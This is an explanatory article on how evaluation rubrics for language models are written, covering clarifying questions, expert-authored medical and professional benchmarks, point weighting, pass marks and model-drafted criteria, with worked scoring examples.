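Some requests leave out information that can't be recovered by reading them more closely. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to classify 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test language models. About 18% lacked information essential to any answer. The paper's example is "What is the best team in the league?", which doesn't specify the league.

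A missing fact is decisive if a good answer depends on it. The cancelled-project request omits the reason the project ended, but a response can leave a blank for it, so the gap isn't decisive. Malaviya and colleagues similarly require each follow-up question to ask for something that would change the best response. For a five-day holiday in Switzerland, one such question is whether the budget is economy, mid-range or luxury, since few hotels would suit all three.

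A rubric author who finds a decisive gap can require a clarifying question, write a conditional criterion or accept several readings. For the Swiss holiday, the criteria could be:

- asks about the budget before planning (required question)
- plans for one budget without saying so (conditional, written as a fault)
- gives a plan that keeps to any one of the three budgets (several readings)

The table shows how four responses fare if the requester in fact wanted an economy trip.

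| Response | Required question | Conditional | Several readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only asks about the budget | passes | passes | fails |
| Economy plan that states its assumption | fails | passes | passes |
| Economy plan with no comment | fails | fails | passes |
| Luxury plan with no comment | fails | fails | passes |

The third response guessed well, but only the rubric that accepts several readings gives it credit, and that rubric gives the luxury plan the same credit. The conditional criterion penalises both silent guesses but lets a response state its guess, so the requester can correct it. Writing the condition as a fault also keeps the scoring simple, because a positive criterion such as "states its assumption about the budget" would count towards the maximum score even for a response that only asked a question and assumed nothing.

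An author who picks one budget and marks every other plan wrong turns a guess into a rule, unless the requester supplied that budget. Malaviya and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing one answer to each follow-up question and giving it to both the model and the judge. Agreement between model judges then rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, and the ranking of some pairs of models reversed. This method tests how well a model adapts to circumstances it is given, but not whether it notices when they are missing.

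AskBench does test that. To build it, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, had a language model remove or blur important details in questions with known answers from mathematics, medicine and other fields. The model also listed what it had removed, and that list became the rubric. One original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain, and asks for a diagnosis based on his ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The reduced version mentions only a patient with chest pain and an ECG. The criteria include the patient's age, his medical history, the sudden onset and the ECG details.

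The tested model then has a conversation of up to three turns and must answer by the last one. If it asks a question, a judge model plays the user and reveals only the information requested. Zhao and colleagues report separately how often the answer is correct and how often the model had obtained every missing fact before answering.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, answered correctly 57% of the time but obtained all the missing facts in only 12% of cases. In at least 44% of cases, it was right without having all of them. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since several of the source tests are multiple choice. Some of the facts may also have been unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues checked 50 of the rubrics and found cases where the missing detail wasn't strictly decisive. Few doctors need the patient's exact age to recognise a heart attack on an ECG. Reporting the two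 figures separately credits a correct guess while still showing that the model never asked for the missing facts.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a stricter version in which the first turn may contain only questions, so a model that answers at once fails even if it is right. Gemini's accuracy fell from 57% to 6%. They describe this version as a stress test that isn't meant to reflect normal conversation. It would be a misleading measure of what requesters want, because someone who gets the right answer immediately has little reason to be dissatisfied.

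The reward they used to train their own model is almost as strict. The model loses 2 points for answering when it should still be gathering information, even if the answer is right, and only 1 point for a wrong answer on the last turn. After training, it obtained all the missing facts in 68% of cases, up from 21%, and its accuracy rose from 33% to 62%. But it also learned to ask unnecessary questions. On the clearly specified tasks in a separate test, it went straight to the answer 63% of the time, down from 100% before training. Every rate reported for those tasks is a multiple of one eighth, so there may have been only eight such tasks.

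Requiring a clarifying question makes sense when a wrong guess could do harm and asking is little trouble, as with chest pain. For the Swiss holiday, most people would probably rather have a plan that states its assumption than a question and no plan, so the conditional criterion fits better. Accepting several readings works for gaps in the request where any reasonable choice would be useful, such as which of two good museums to include.

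A rubric author who requires a clarifying question also has to decide how to grade a response that only asks it. If asking is worth 5 of 20 points and the other 15 are for the content of the answer, a response that sensibly stops to ask scores 0.25, and one that guesses can score 0.75. AskBench avoids this problem by continuing the conversation. An evaluator who grades single responses can instead write two lists of criteria, one for responses that ask and one for responses that answer.

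## How experts write the criteria

Teams that build benchmarks for professional work hire experts to make these decisions and give them a procedure to follow, so that hundreds of people write criteria in roughly the same way. For HealthBench, OpenAI recruited 262 physicians who, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, had practised in 60 countries. They wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message that the tested model must answer. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Chinese medical benchmark, gives HealthBench's total as 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Dividing the total by 5,000 gives a mean of only 9.7, perhaps because the total counts a criterion once even when many conversations share it.

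HealthBench's shared criteria, called consensus criteria, describe behaviour on which physicians agreed. Ravichandran and colleagues report that 3,671 of the conversations, or 73%, have at least one consensus criterion with positive points. In one of their examples, a doctor writes that a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is getting worse fast and losing oxygen. One criterion gives 5 points for an early and clear emergency referral, and it would suit almost any emergency. The assistant from the researchers' company suggested a drug regimen and ways to ease breathing, but no referral, and scored 5 out of 10. HealthBench's rubrics therefore mix criteria that fit a whole group of requests with criteria that fit only one.

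### Conversations that nobody needed answered

Zheng and colleagues describe HealthBench's conversations as largely model-generated. Some came from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model fail, and others started from search queries. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) quotes OpenAI's definition of the task as "to provide the best possible response to the user's last message". In most of these conversations, that message did not come from a user who needed an answer.

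The requester's goal can then only mean the goal that a person who sent these words would probably have. A physician can infer it from the text and from experience with similar patients, but if two physicians infer different goals, there is no requester to ask. Red-teaming does involve a real person, but that person is trying to expose the model's mistakes. Someone who pretends to be a patient demanding antibiotics for a cold doesn't want antibiotics, so the rubric's author has to write criteria for the imagined patient.

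Model-generated messages also make it riskier to draw inferences from passing details, such as the two newcomers in the cancelled-project request. A model that invents a patient may add an occupation or a pet just to make the message realistic, and a physician who bases a criterion on that detail gives it a significance it doesn't have. But developers who generate conversations can include as many rare emergencies as the benchmark needs without using anyone's medical records.

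### Experts who write the request as well

OpenAI changed this arrangement for HealthBench Professional, which it released in April 2026. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review for medical staff, describes the procedure. Physicians held conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of ChatGPT for medical staff, many of them during their routine clinical, academic and research work. About a third of the final set came from red-teaming. Each example then went through three phases:

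1. The physician who created the conversation wrote the rubric and gave a rating from 1 to 7.
2. Another physician independently reviewed the example for realism, difficulty and the quality of the rubric.
3. A final adjudication resolved ambiguities and confirmed that the example was clinically accurate and relevant.

At least three physicians worked on every example. OpenAI started with 15,079 candidates and kept 525, about 3.5%. Of those kept, almost half are about patient care, 27% are writing and documentation tasks, and 15% are about medical research.

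For the conversations from routine work, the person who made the request also writes the rubric, and so knows things an outsider would have to guess. A doctor who asked for a summary knows whether a colleague or the patient's family will read it. But this knowledge can also lead to unfair criteria. If the doctor's hospital has no MRI scanner and the conversation never mentions this, a criterion against recommending an MRI penalises models for not knowing something they weren't told. An independent reviewer who sees only the conversation should be able to notice the problem. The method also requires the requester to be an expert, and most people who ask about a rash couldn't write a medical rubric.

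Zheng and colleagues also had physicians write both the cases and the criteria, drawing on their own experience or on real cases with identifying details removed. But in 1,004 of the 2,500 cases, the intended reader is a patient, relative or other layperson, so the physician is again imagining what someone else wants.

For *Xpertbench*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked professionals in fields such as finance, law and education for tasks from their own work. Each contributor could submit up to three tasks, with a reference answer for each. A language model then drafted a rubric from the task and the reference answer, and the contributor or another expert developed it into the final criteria. Starting from a draft saves experts effort and gives the rubrics a common structure, but experts may be slower to notice what the draft leaves out.

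Liu and colleagues kept only tasks with clearly definable success criteria and excluded those that depended on subjective preference. This makes grading more consistent, but it also removes the requests where the requester's own view matters most. For example, a lawyer who wants a letter to sound like her other letters is the best judge of whether it does.

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests whether models recognise what kind of problem a professional faces. Of its 223 tasks, 185 come from real professional incidents and the rest from existing benchmarks. Maloo made sure the materials contain every fact a practitioner would need, which guards against criteria that depend on private knowledge. He also rewrote files that gave the answer away, such as a contract review that described some terms as "Surprisingly loose". At least three language models drafted each rubric independently, to keep one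 model's blind spots out of it, and Maloo chose the best criteria.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the requests | Who wrote the criteria | Points | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | mostly models | physicians | −10 to +10 | none |
| HealthBench Professional | physicians | the same physicians | −10 to +10 | none |
| ClinConsensus | physicians | physicians | all equal | 10 of 30 criteria |
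| XpertBench | professionals | a model, then experts | 1 to 10 | none |
| KWBench | mostly adapted from real incidents | several models, then Maloo | by tier | every mandatory criterion |

### Whether authors see responses first

The annotators for *RubricBench* hadn't seen any responses, but in OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, physicians review example responses, describe the ideal behaviour and identify failures. According to TechTarget, each of HealthBench Professional's writers had written a conversation with ChatGPT for Clinicians, so they had seen responses too.

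An author who has seen a failure can name it precisely. Someone writing criteria for the cancelled-project speech might never think to check for an invented reason until they read a model's speech that blames budget cuts. But the criteria then reflect the faults of the models the author saw. OpenMFM points out that physicians rated difficulty against OpenAI's own models, which could distort comparisons with other companies' models. The direction of the distortion is hard to predict, because criteria that list the typical faults of OpenAI's models would lower those models' scores, while criteria that credit something an author liked in their answers would raise them.

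Maloo tried to write specific criteria without looking at responses. Before evaluating any model, he consulted practitioners and listed the errors he expected on each task. One task is to draft a performance improvement plan, a document that sets out what an employee must do better, for a senior engineer who has driven colleagues away. According to the task files, the engineer once sued a former employer and is the only person who maintains three critical systems. An experienced manager would see that the plan may end up as evidence in court. The criteria therefore require goals the engineer can meet alone, since he could otherwise blame uncooperative colleagues, and they rule out feedback from peers, which he could call a conspiracy. Every frontier model wrote a conventional plan with shared and subjective goals.

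In one task, the manager doesn't ask for a plan that would hold up in court, but the files strongly imply that one is needed. In KWBench, 74% of tasks have at least one mandatory criterion about avoiding a specific wrong answer. Practitioners are good at predicting junior colleagues' mistakes but may be worse at predicting mistakes peculiar to models, such as citing a study that doesn't exist.

After the criteria are finished, model responses can also affect which cases stay in a benchmark. Zheng and colleagues had physicians grade answers from DeepSeek V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and dropped the cases whose combined scores were above 50%. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*, OpenAI selected examples for quality, representativeness and difficulty. The last two aims conflict, since OpenAI made difficult cases about 3.5 times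 as common as they would otherwise have been.

Developers want difficult cases because good models end up with similar scores on easy ones. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) reran eight benchmarks on the same eight models. It dropped HealthBench because the scores hardly distinguished the models, and kept HealthBench Professional.

Selecting for low scores also selects for faulty rubrics, because a low score can mean either that the request is hard or that the rubric is wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rubrics are faulty, and models do badly on all of those and on 30% of the 900 sound ones. A developer who keeps only the low-scoring cases has 100 faulty and 270 sound rubrics, so the faulty share rises from 10% to 27%. Zheng and colleagues had senior clinicians audit about 20% of the cases that passed the screening, which would catch some of the faulty rubrics.

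### How many criteria, and how easy

The number of criteria varies widely. HealthBench has a median of 11, KWBench has about 15 per task, and most XpertBench tasks have between 15 and 40, although the average is only 17. Zheng and colleagues used exactly 30 for each case. In a pilot, they found that too few criteria missed important content, too many spread the evaluation over minor details, and most cases needed between 28 and 32.

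A fixed number of criteria makes scores easier to compare across cases, but it also forces writers to fill the list even when a case is simple. For simpler cases, Zheng and colleagues used a larger proportion of criteria shared across cases, which cover things like communication and safety notices. A model can earn a fair number of points from these shared criteria because they are easier to meet. Across 11 models, responses met 60.2% of them, compared with 38.8% of the criteria about the clinical content of the case.

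Experts' time is another limit. Zheng and colleagues estimate that physicians spent 8 to 16 hours writing each case, depending on difficulty, and that review took another 2 to 4 hours. For all 2,500 cases, the writing alone comes to about 29,600 hours. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) describes a way to reuse parts of a rubric across patients. Its rubrics combine five shared dimensions and templates for each of six phases of care, such as staging and follow-up, with criteria specific to the patient. The benchmark has 17,688 criteria for 941 clinical tasks, about 19 each.

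Maloo limits both the total number of criteria and the number of easy ones. Each task has mandatory, good-to-have and ideal criteria, normally five of each. Checks that any strong model should pass, such as repeating a figure from the files, share a single mandatory criterion.

The cancelled-project rubric shows why an author might want this. Both responses say early that the project is cancelled, which is worth 10 of the 20 positive points. Without that criterion, Response A falls from 0.30 to (4 − 8)/10 = −0.40 and Response B from 0.80 to 6/10 = 0.60, so the gap between them doubles. But a speech that never mentions the cancellation would then lose no points for the omission, even though the cancellation is the one thing the requester certainly wanted to convey. Maloo's solution avoids this problem because a response that fails the combined easy criterion scores zero for the whole task.

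The wording of the criteria matters as much as their number. The UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench*, a guide to running the benchmark, includes a criterion worth 5 points that reads "Explains indication for insulin therapy". It doesn't specify the indication, so the judge has to know it already to tell whether the explanation is right. Liu and colleagues require each criterion to name the concrete content a response should contain and to cover only one requirement. Maloo requires criteria to call for a reason where possible, because a response can mention the right fact without showing an understanding of why it matters.

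### Setting the points

The haemophilia rubric from HealthBench shows how much a response's score depends on the points assigned to each criterion. Its two criteria about calling for help are worth +10 and −10, and its two about treatment are worth +7 for fluids and +8 for a specific dose. The table shows how the scores of two responses change with the penalty. One response only tells the clinician to call for help, and the other recommends fluids and a dose but doesn't mention calling anyone.

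| Penalty for not directing to emergency help | Only calls for help | Fluids and dose, no call |
|---|---|---|
| −10 (the physician's choice) | 10/25 = 0.40 | (15 − 10)/25 = 0.20 |
| −5 | 10/25 = 0.40 | (15 − 5)/25 = 0.40 |
| no penalty | 10/25 = 0.40 | 15/25 = 0.60 |

The ranking reverses at a penalty of 5. The treatment criteria are worth 15 points together, so calling for help comes out ahead only if its reward and the penalty for omitting it add up to more than 15. A single criterion can't do this because the scale stops at 10, so the rubric has to count the omission twice, even though that looks like a mistake. A physician who assigns points to one criterion at a time may not notice such effects, so it helps to invent two or three plausible responses and check that the scores put them in the right order.

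Zheng and colleagues give all criteria equal weight, so rubric writers don't have to agree on how many points each one is worth. But in this rubric, the response that never calls for help would win by two criteria to one. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect how serious an error is, and they leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

Liu and colleagues ask experts to label each criterion essential, important or optional, and to give it a weight from 1 to 10. Experts can spread the weights however they like, so one who gives every criterion an 8 or a 9 has in effect weighted them equally.

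XpertBench has no negative points, so criteria writers have to phrase a fault as something to avoid, and a response can earn points by saying nothing. If the criterion about the invented reason became "invents no reason" and earned 8 points, the positive total for the cancelled project would be 28, and a blank response would score 8/28 = 0.29. With the original −8, a blank response scores 0.

### Pass marks

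Points allow a response to make up for one failure with several successes. Sometimes this is wrong. In the performance improvement plan, a single goal that depends on colleagues may be enough for the engineer's lawyer, however good the rest is. Maloo therefore sets the score to zero if a response fails any mandatory criterion. Otherwise,

score = 0.40 + 0.35 × (share of good-to-have criteria met) + 0.25 × (share of ideal criteria met)

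With five mandatory criteria and ten others, a response that misses one mandatory criterion scores 0 even if it meets the other 14. A response that meets only the five mandatory ones scores 0.40. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of 16 models, met all the mandatory criteria on 27.9% of the tasks. Responses that scored 0 still met about half of the non-mandatory criteria, so a plain average would have given many of them a middling score even though they solved the wrong problem.

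Counting failed tasks in the average affects which model comes first. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 22.6% over all tasks and GPT-5.4 averaged 17.7%. Over only the tasks each model passed, GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead, at 84.1% to 82.6%. The models passed different sets of tasks, so the second comparison doesn't show that GPT-5.4 writes better answers.

Mandatory criteria also make the judge's mistakes matter more. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that a response meets, and the mistakes are independent, a perfect response would pass five mandatory criteria only 77% of the time. Mandatory criteria should therefore be few, and they suit requests where an expert can name the failure that would ruin the answer.

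Zheng and colleagues use a softer rule. A response must meet at least 10 of the 30 criteria to get any credit. Meeting 10 earns 1/21 of the full mark, and each further criterion adds another 1/21. They chose 10 because physicians' answers to 285 of the cases met 10.2 criteria on average, as graded by other physicians. The median was 9, though, so at least half of those answers would have earned nothing.

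The pass mark is meant to stop models from collecting scattered points without covering the case. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria but scored 32.9% under this rule. The pass mark also partly addresses the concern about rewarding good manners. In roughly half of the cases, a response could in theory reach the mark of 10 with cross-cutting criteria alone, but only about 1% of the responses that reached it did so.

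The rule has a drawback when evaluators average over cases, because it can rank an uneven model above a steadier one that meets more criteria. Suppose one model meets 11 criteria on each of two cases, and another meets 15 on one and 5 on the other. The steady model meets 22 criteria in total and the uneven model 20. With the pass mark, the steady model earns 2/21 on each case, an average of 0.10. The uneven model earns 6/21 and 0, an average of 0.14. It ranks higher, although the person who sent the second request would prefer the steady model's response.

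### Who reviews the criteria

All the teams have someone other than the author check at least part of the work. In XpertBench, at least one more expert in the field checks each criterion for accuracy, clarity and weight, and returns it for revision until any problems are fixed. Senior experts also check about 30% of the tasks. A second physician reviews every ClinConsensus case, but the depth of this review varies between the groups that wrote the cases. In the largest group, quality reviewers sampled 10% to 30% of each author's work, depending on its quality, while another group had about 80% of its cases checked for content. KWBench's practitioners confirmed that the scenarios were realistic, the difficulty was right and the documented reasoning matched how an expert would think. Maloo himself made the final selection of criteria, so his preferences have more influence than any one author's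 would in a benchmark with hundreds of authors.

Reviewers catch errors in expert rubrics, but they also tend to remove criteria the author can't justify to a colleague. This gets rid of personal taste, but it can also remove a correct reading of an unusual requester. If a doctor who asked for a one-line answer includes a criterion against longer ones, a reviewer who considers a full explanation good practice may delete it. In HealthBench Professional, the reviewer would have to ask the doctor, a real person who took part in the process, whether such a criterion reflects what the doctor wanted or a whim.

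### Opinion and guidelines

A physician's criterion may rest on a clinical guideline, on training from twenty years ago or on the habits of one hospital, and its wording doesn't show which. The physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria had worked in 60 countries, where medical practice differs. One could therefore object that the scores measure agreement with physicians' opinions rather than with medical evidence.

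Zheng and colleagues deal with this partly by having physicians write the clinical criteria with reference to guidelines and local practice. The senior clinicians who audited cases also checked that they agreed with Chinese and international guidelines. When a criterion cites a guideline, a reviewer can check it against that guideline instead of relying only on their own opinion.

Experts still need judgement when they work from guidelines. Guidelines differ between countries, and Zheng and colleagues gave their rubric writers a list of shared criteria that puts Chinese guidelines first, then East Asian ones, with European and American ones later. Guidelines also change, so a rubric that requires a particular dose can become wrong. For this reason, the InclusionMed Collaboration checks whether a benchmark's reference standards still apply before including it. Many of the things a requester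 needs aren't in any guideline. Guidelines describe the McRoberts manoeuvre for someone attending a birth, but the HealthBench physician had to notice that the person asking was the one in labour.

Some shared criteria in ClinConsensus come from the law. One requires a legal risk warning whenever a response recommends a prescription drug. A regulator may insist on this, but few patients want it. Mixing such criteria with the others lowers the scores of answers that fail them but would have served the requester just as well.

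Physicians' own scores offer a rough check on how far the criteria reflect habit. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that specialists with unlimited time and web access averaged 43.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional. If the criteria only recorded what physicians normally do, the specialists should have done better. One explanation is that rubric authors list everything a thorough answer could contain, while a doctor replying to a colleague writes down only the part that matters. OpenAI made a similar point about the original HealthBench, noting that doctors don't usually write chat-style responses to medical questions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Clinicians differ in whether they want the thorough answer or the short one, and only a rubric author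 who asked the question personally can know which was wanted.

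## How language models draft the criteria

The physicians who worked with Zheng and colleagues needed 8 to 16 hours to write each case, and few evaluators can pay for that thousands of times. A language model drafts a rubric in seconds. The draft's content depends largely on what the evaluator gives the model, which may be the request alone, expert-written rubrics for similar requests, or two answers to compare.

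### From the request alone

In TICK, which Cook and colleagues proposed in 2024, a model reads the request and writes a list of yes-or-no questions. A judge then answers the questions for each response. The method needs no examples or experts.

*RubricRAG* includes a full rubric, with points, drafted from a request alone. Dhole and Agichtein gave Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, the question from the person in labour at a rural health post and told it to write criteria as a physician would. One of its ten criteria gives 5 points to a response that "Recommends immediate transfer to a facility with obstetric/surgical capabilities if complications arise", which the physician's rubric also rewards. But much of the draft is vaguer, such as "Acknowledges uncertainty where appropriate", and it has no criterion like the physician's on raising the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first.

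Five of the ten criteria also have the wrong sign. For example, the model wrote "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care" and attached −5 points, so a judge who applies the rubric literally deducts five points from a response for correctly avoiding such suggestions. The five penalties add up to 17, and so do the rubric's positive points, so a response that did everything right would score (17 − 17)/17 = 0. The mistake may be common, since the physicians' own answers to 300 HealthBench questions averaged −0.035 under rubrics drafted this way, compared with 0.37 under the physicians' rubrics.

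An evaluator can also have the model draft criteria in several roles and merge the lists. For the cancelled project, a model playing a newcomer might write "says what happens to people who have just joined", and one playing a personnel officer might write "makes no promises about jobs". Playing roles makes the drafts more varied, but it gives the model no new information about the requester, who may not share the personnel officer's concerns.

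### From expert rubrics for similar requests

*RubricRAG* proposes adding examples to the prompt. Software searches a collection of questions that already have expert rubrics and gives the model the 20 closest in meaning to the new question, along with their rubrics. The model then writes a rubric for the new question. For the labour question, the new draft takes off 9 points if a response "Fails to address the user's context of limited resources and lack of advanced equipment", which is much closer to this requester's situation than anything in the earlier draft.

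Dhole and Agichtein measured how similar the drafted rubrics were to the physicians' rubrics. A small judge model rated the similarity of pairs of criteria. For each criterion in either rubric, the software found the best match in the other, then combined the average ratings from both directions into a figure between 0 and 1. The researchers also scored the same answers with both sets of rubrics and checked how well the two rankings agreed.

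| Examples in the prompt | Similarity to physicians' criteria | Rank correlation of scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.521 | 0.426 | −0.035 |
| Random questions with their rubrics | 0.548 | 0.466 | 0.397 |
| Similar questions with their rubrics | 0.567 | 0.545 | 0.408 |
| (Physicians' rubrics) | | | 0.366 |

Random examples were enough to bring the average score close to the physicians', probably because any example shows how negative points work. Choosing examples from similar questions mainly improved the ranking of answers. A correlation of 0.545 is still moderate, so the drafted rubrics would often rank answers differently from the physicians'. Training the model on thousands of physicians' rubrics worked less well than showing it 20 of them. The trained model's criteria shared more words with the physicians' than the untrained model's did without examples, but were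 less similar in meaning (0.481).

Examples also made the drafts more repetitive, raising the share of criteria pairs that largely overlapped from 13% to 17%. The new draft for the labour question gives 10 points for advising transfer to a better-equipped facility, another 10 for explaining that complications need rapid transfer, and −10 for failing to stress the need for rapid transfer. The physician's rubric for this question also covers transfer in at least four criteria, so the model may have picked up the repetition from the examples.

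Neither draft reflects that the person asking is in labour. The version with examples rewards steps such as monitoring maternal and fetal vital signs and securing the mother's position, which is advice for a midwife. A model can learn what an obstetric emergency requires from rubrics for similar questions, but it can't learn from them who is asking the current one.

### From a better and a worse response

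A model can find more specific criteria if it reads two answers and knows which one people preferred. *OpenRubrics*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, gives the example of a request to put "I was delighted to hear from you" into the negative. The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". Both would meet a criterion that required only a negative sentence. After comparing them, the model added that the response should "maintain the original sentence's grammatical structure and key components". Only the preferred answer does so, because the other drops "delighted".

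The same model then judges the pair using its own draft, and Liu and colleagues keep the draft only if the verdict matches the recorded preference. This removes rubrics that lead the model to the wrong answer, but it is a weak test. With a single pair, a useless rubric passes whenever the judge guesses correctly or would have picked the better answer anyway. A rubric can also pass because of an accidental difference between the answers. If people happened to prefer the longer answer, "has at least three paragraphs" would pass. For the science and medical requests, the recorded preferences came from other models' rankings, not from people.

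When a rubric is used in practice, nobody has labelled the answers yet, so Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 35,700 requests to write criteria from the request alone. They trained a second copy to judge answers with those criteria. Together, the two copies picked the better answer 70.1% of the time on average across several benchmarks, compared with 57.7% when Qwen3-8B did both jobs without this training. Because the judge was also trained, the gain can't be credited entirely to better criteria.

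In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) use comparisons between answers to find what an existing rubric misses. Their example is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this and get full marks. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which helps someone running the test, while the other adds an unhelpful aside about solubility in acid.

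To catch such differences, they have OpenAI's o3-mini compare pairs of answers while another model is in training, one from the current model and one from an earlier version of it. They prompt o3-mini to list differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turn them into weighted criteria, and forbid it to add criteria from its own knowledge. After it merges duplicates, eight pairs yield about eight new criteria per request. One of them is "The response avoids over-specification and over-enumeration."

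Nobody tells o3-mini which response is better, so it has to decide whether each difference is a merit or a fault. The two speeches about the cancelled project show how it could get this wrong. Only Response A gives a reason for the cancellation, and a drafter might well reward it for that. The drafter would have to check the request to see that the requester never gave a reason and that Response A made one up.

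### How far generated criteria fall short

*RubricBench* measures how useful generated criteria are to a judge. Its researchers took pairs of answers from existing collections in which one answer had the label "better", and kept 1,147 that are hard to judge. A pair qualified on at least one of three grounds:

- The request makes several demands, some of them unstated.
- The worse answer looks better, because it is at least one and a half times as long, is better formatted or sounds more confident.
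- The reasoning is faulty in ways that the final answer doesn't reveal.

The annotators wrote their criteria from the request alone, usually four to six per request. Judges then picked the better answer with no rubric, with criteria they had written themselves, and with the human criteria. A judge that guessed would be right about 50% of the time.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
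|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

DeepSeek did worse than chance without a rubric because many of the worse answers look better. It did much better when it wrote its own criteria first, but GPT-5.1 gained only three points from doing the same. The human criteria added another 22 to 28 points for every judge in the table.

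The gap was widest on safety requests. Gemini 3 Flash chose the better answer in 25.3% of the safety pairs when it used its own criteria and in 91.3% when it used the human ones. According to *RubricBench*, the human criteria specify when a response should refuse, which model-written criteria seldom do. If a rubric lists only what a complete answer contains, a correct refusal fails nearly every criterion. The paper also gives two ordinary requests for which a generated rubric reversed the verdict.

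The researchers then compared the criteria themselves, using five published drafting methods.

| Method | Criteria per request | Human criteria recovered | Generated criteria with no human match |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

The generated criteria were also more often unnecessary to the request (17.9% had the lowest necessity rating, compared with 10.1% of the human-written ones) and more often extremely strict (12.8% compared with 7.7%).

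Sampling more rubrics didn't improve accuracy. GPT-4o-mini fell slightly, from 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed around 57%. A model that overlooks a requirement the first time will probably overlook it again, so extra samples mostly repeat the criteria it already has. Having the model revise its draft made no consistent difference either. But with two randomly chosen human criteria, Gemini's accuracy rose to 75.4%, and with eight it reached 85.3%.

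Some errors remained even with the human criteria. In one case, both answers met every criterion, and the judge broke the tie with a consideration that wasn't in the rubric. In others, it noted that an answer failed an essential criterion and chose it anyway because the explanation was better.

### What the gap doesn't show

The pairs in *RubricBench* are hard by design, and the researchers used model-written evaluations to find the ones with faulty reasoning, which may have favoured pairs that models misjudge. On ordinary pairs, a model can do worse when it writes its own criteria. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on three general collections. It averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with its own criteria. They suggest that the criteria displaced an overall impression that was mostly sound. Those collections have no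 human criteria, so it is unknown how much such criteria would have helped.

The figures for judges without a rubric also depend on the set-up. When Sun and colleagues repeated the *RubricBench* test, GPT-4o-mini scored 56.1% without a rubric, 16 points higher than in the original, and 51.8% with criteria it wrote itself. Across five judges, the score was about 57% both with self-written criteria and without a rubric. The advantage of human criteria is more consistent, since GPT-OSS-120B scored 83.1% with them in this test and 84.7% in the original.

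The hallucination rate in *RubricBench* needs the most caution. It is the share of generated criteria with no human match, so it counts any criterion the annotators didn't include, and they aimed for a short list of essentials. If the human list has five criteria and a model writes 15, including those five, the other ten count as hallucinated, a rate of 67%, even if they are all sensible. Long lists therefore get a high rate almost automatically. The share of human criteria recovered is a better guide, though annotators can also include criteria that aren't needed. Most of these methods recover half or less, which is a poor result.

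For safety and reasoning requests, the researchers spot-checked the finished human rubrics against model responses to make sure the rubrics distinguished good responses from bad ones. This gave the human rubrics an advantage unrelated to their writers' insight, since the models' rubrics had no such check. The models' rubrics did worst on safety requests.

Neither the humans who wrote the criteria nor the people who labelled the better answers had made the requests. An accuracy of 85% therefore shows that one group of outsiders can write criteria that largely reproduce another group's preferences. That is useful to a developer who wants answers most readers will like, but, as with HealthBench, it is weaker evidence that the criteria capture what the requester wanted.

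### Learning which criteria matter

Sun and colleagues tried to close the gap without any human criteria. They think models' own criteria fail because they describe good answers in general, such as clear and complete ones, when a judge needs criteria that separate two close candidates. Their method builds a bank of such criteria from 36,591 pairs of answers with a known preference:

1. GPT-OSS-120B reads each pair and proposes criteria that tell the better answer from the worse. Software merges duplicates.
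2. A small network learns which criteria apply to which requests, and each criterion gets a general weight.
3. The researchers pick out the pairs that the bank still gets wrong or only just gets right. A model writes further bad answers that are hard to tell from the good ones, and proposes new criteria to separate them.
4. They refit the weights and delete criteria that contribute little. The whole process runs for three rounds.

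For a new request, the software selects six criteria, and a judge compares two answers on each. The result is a margin:

margin = sum over the criteria of (relevance to the request × general weight × verdict)

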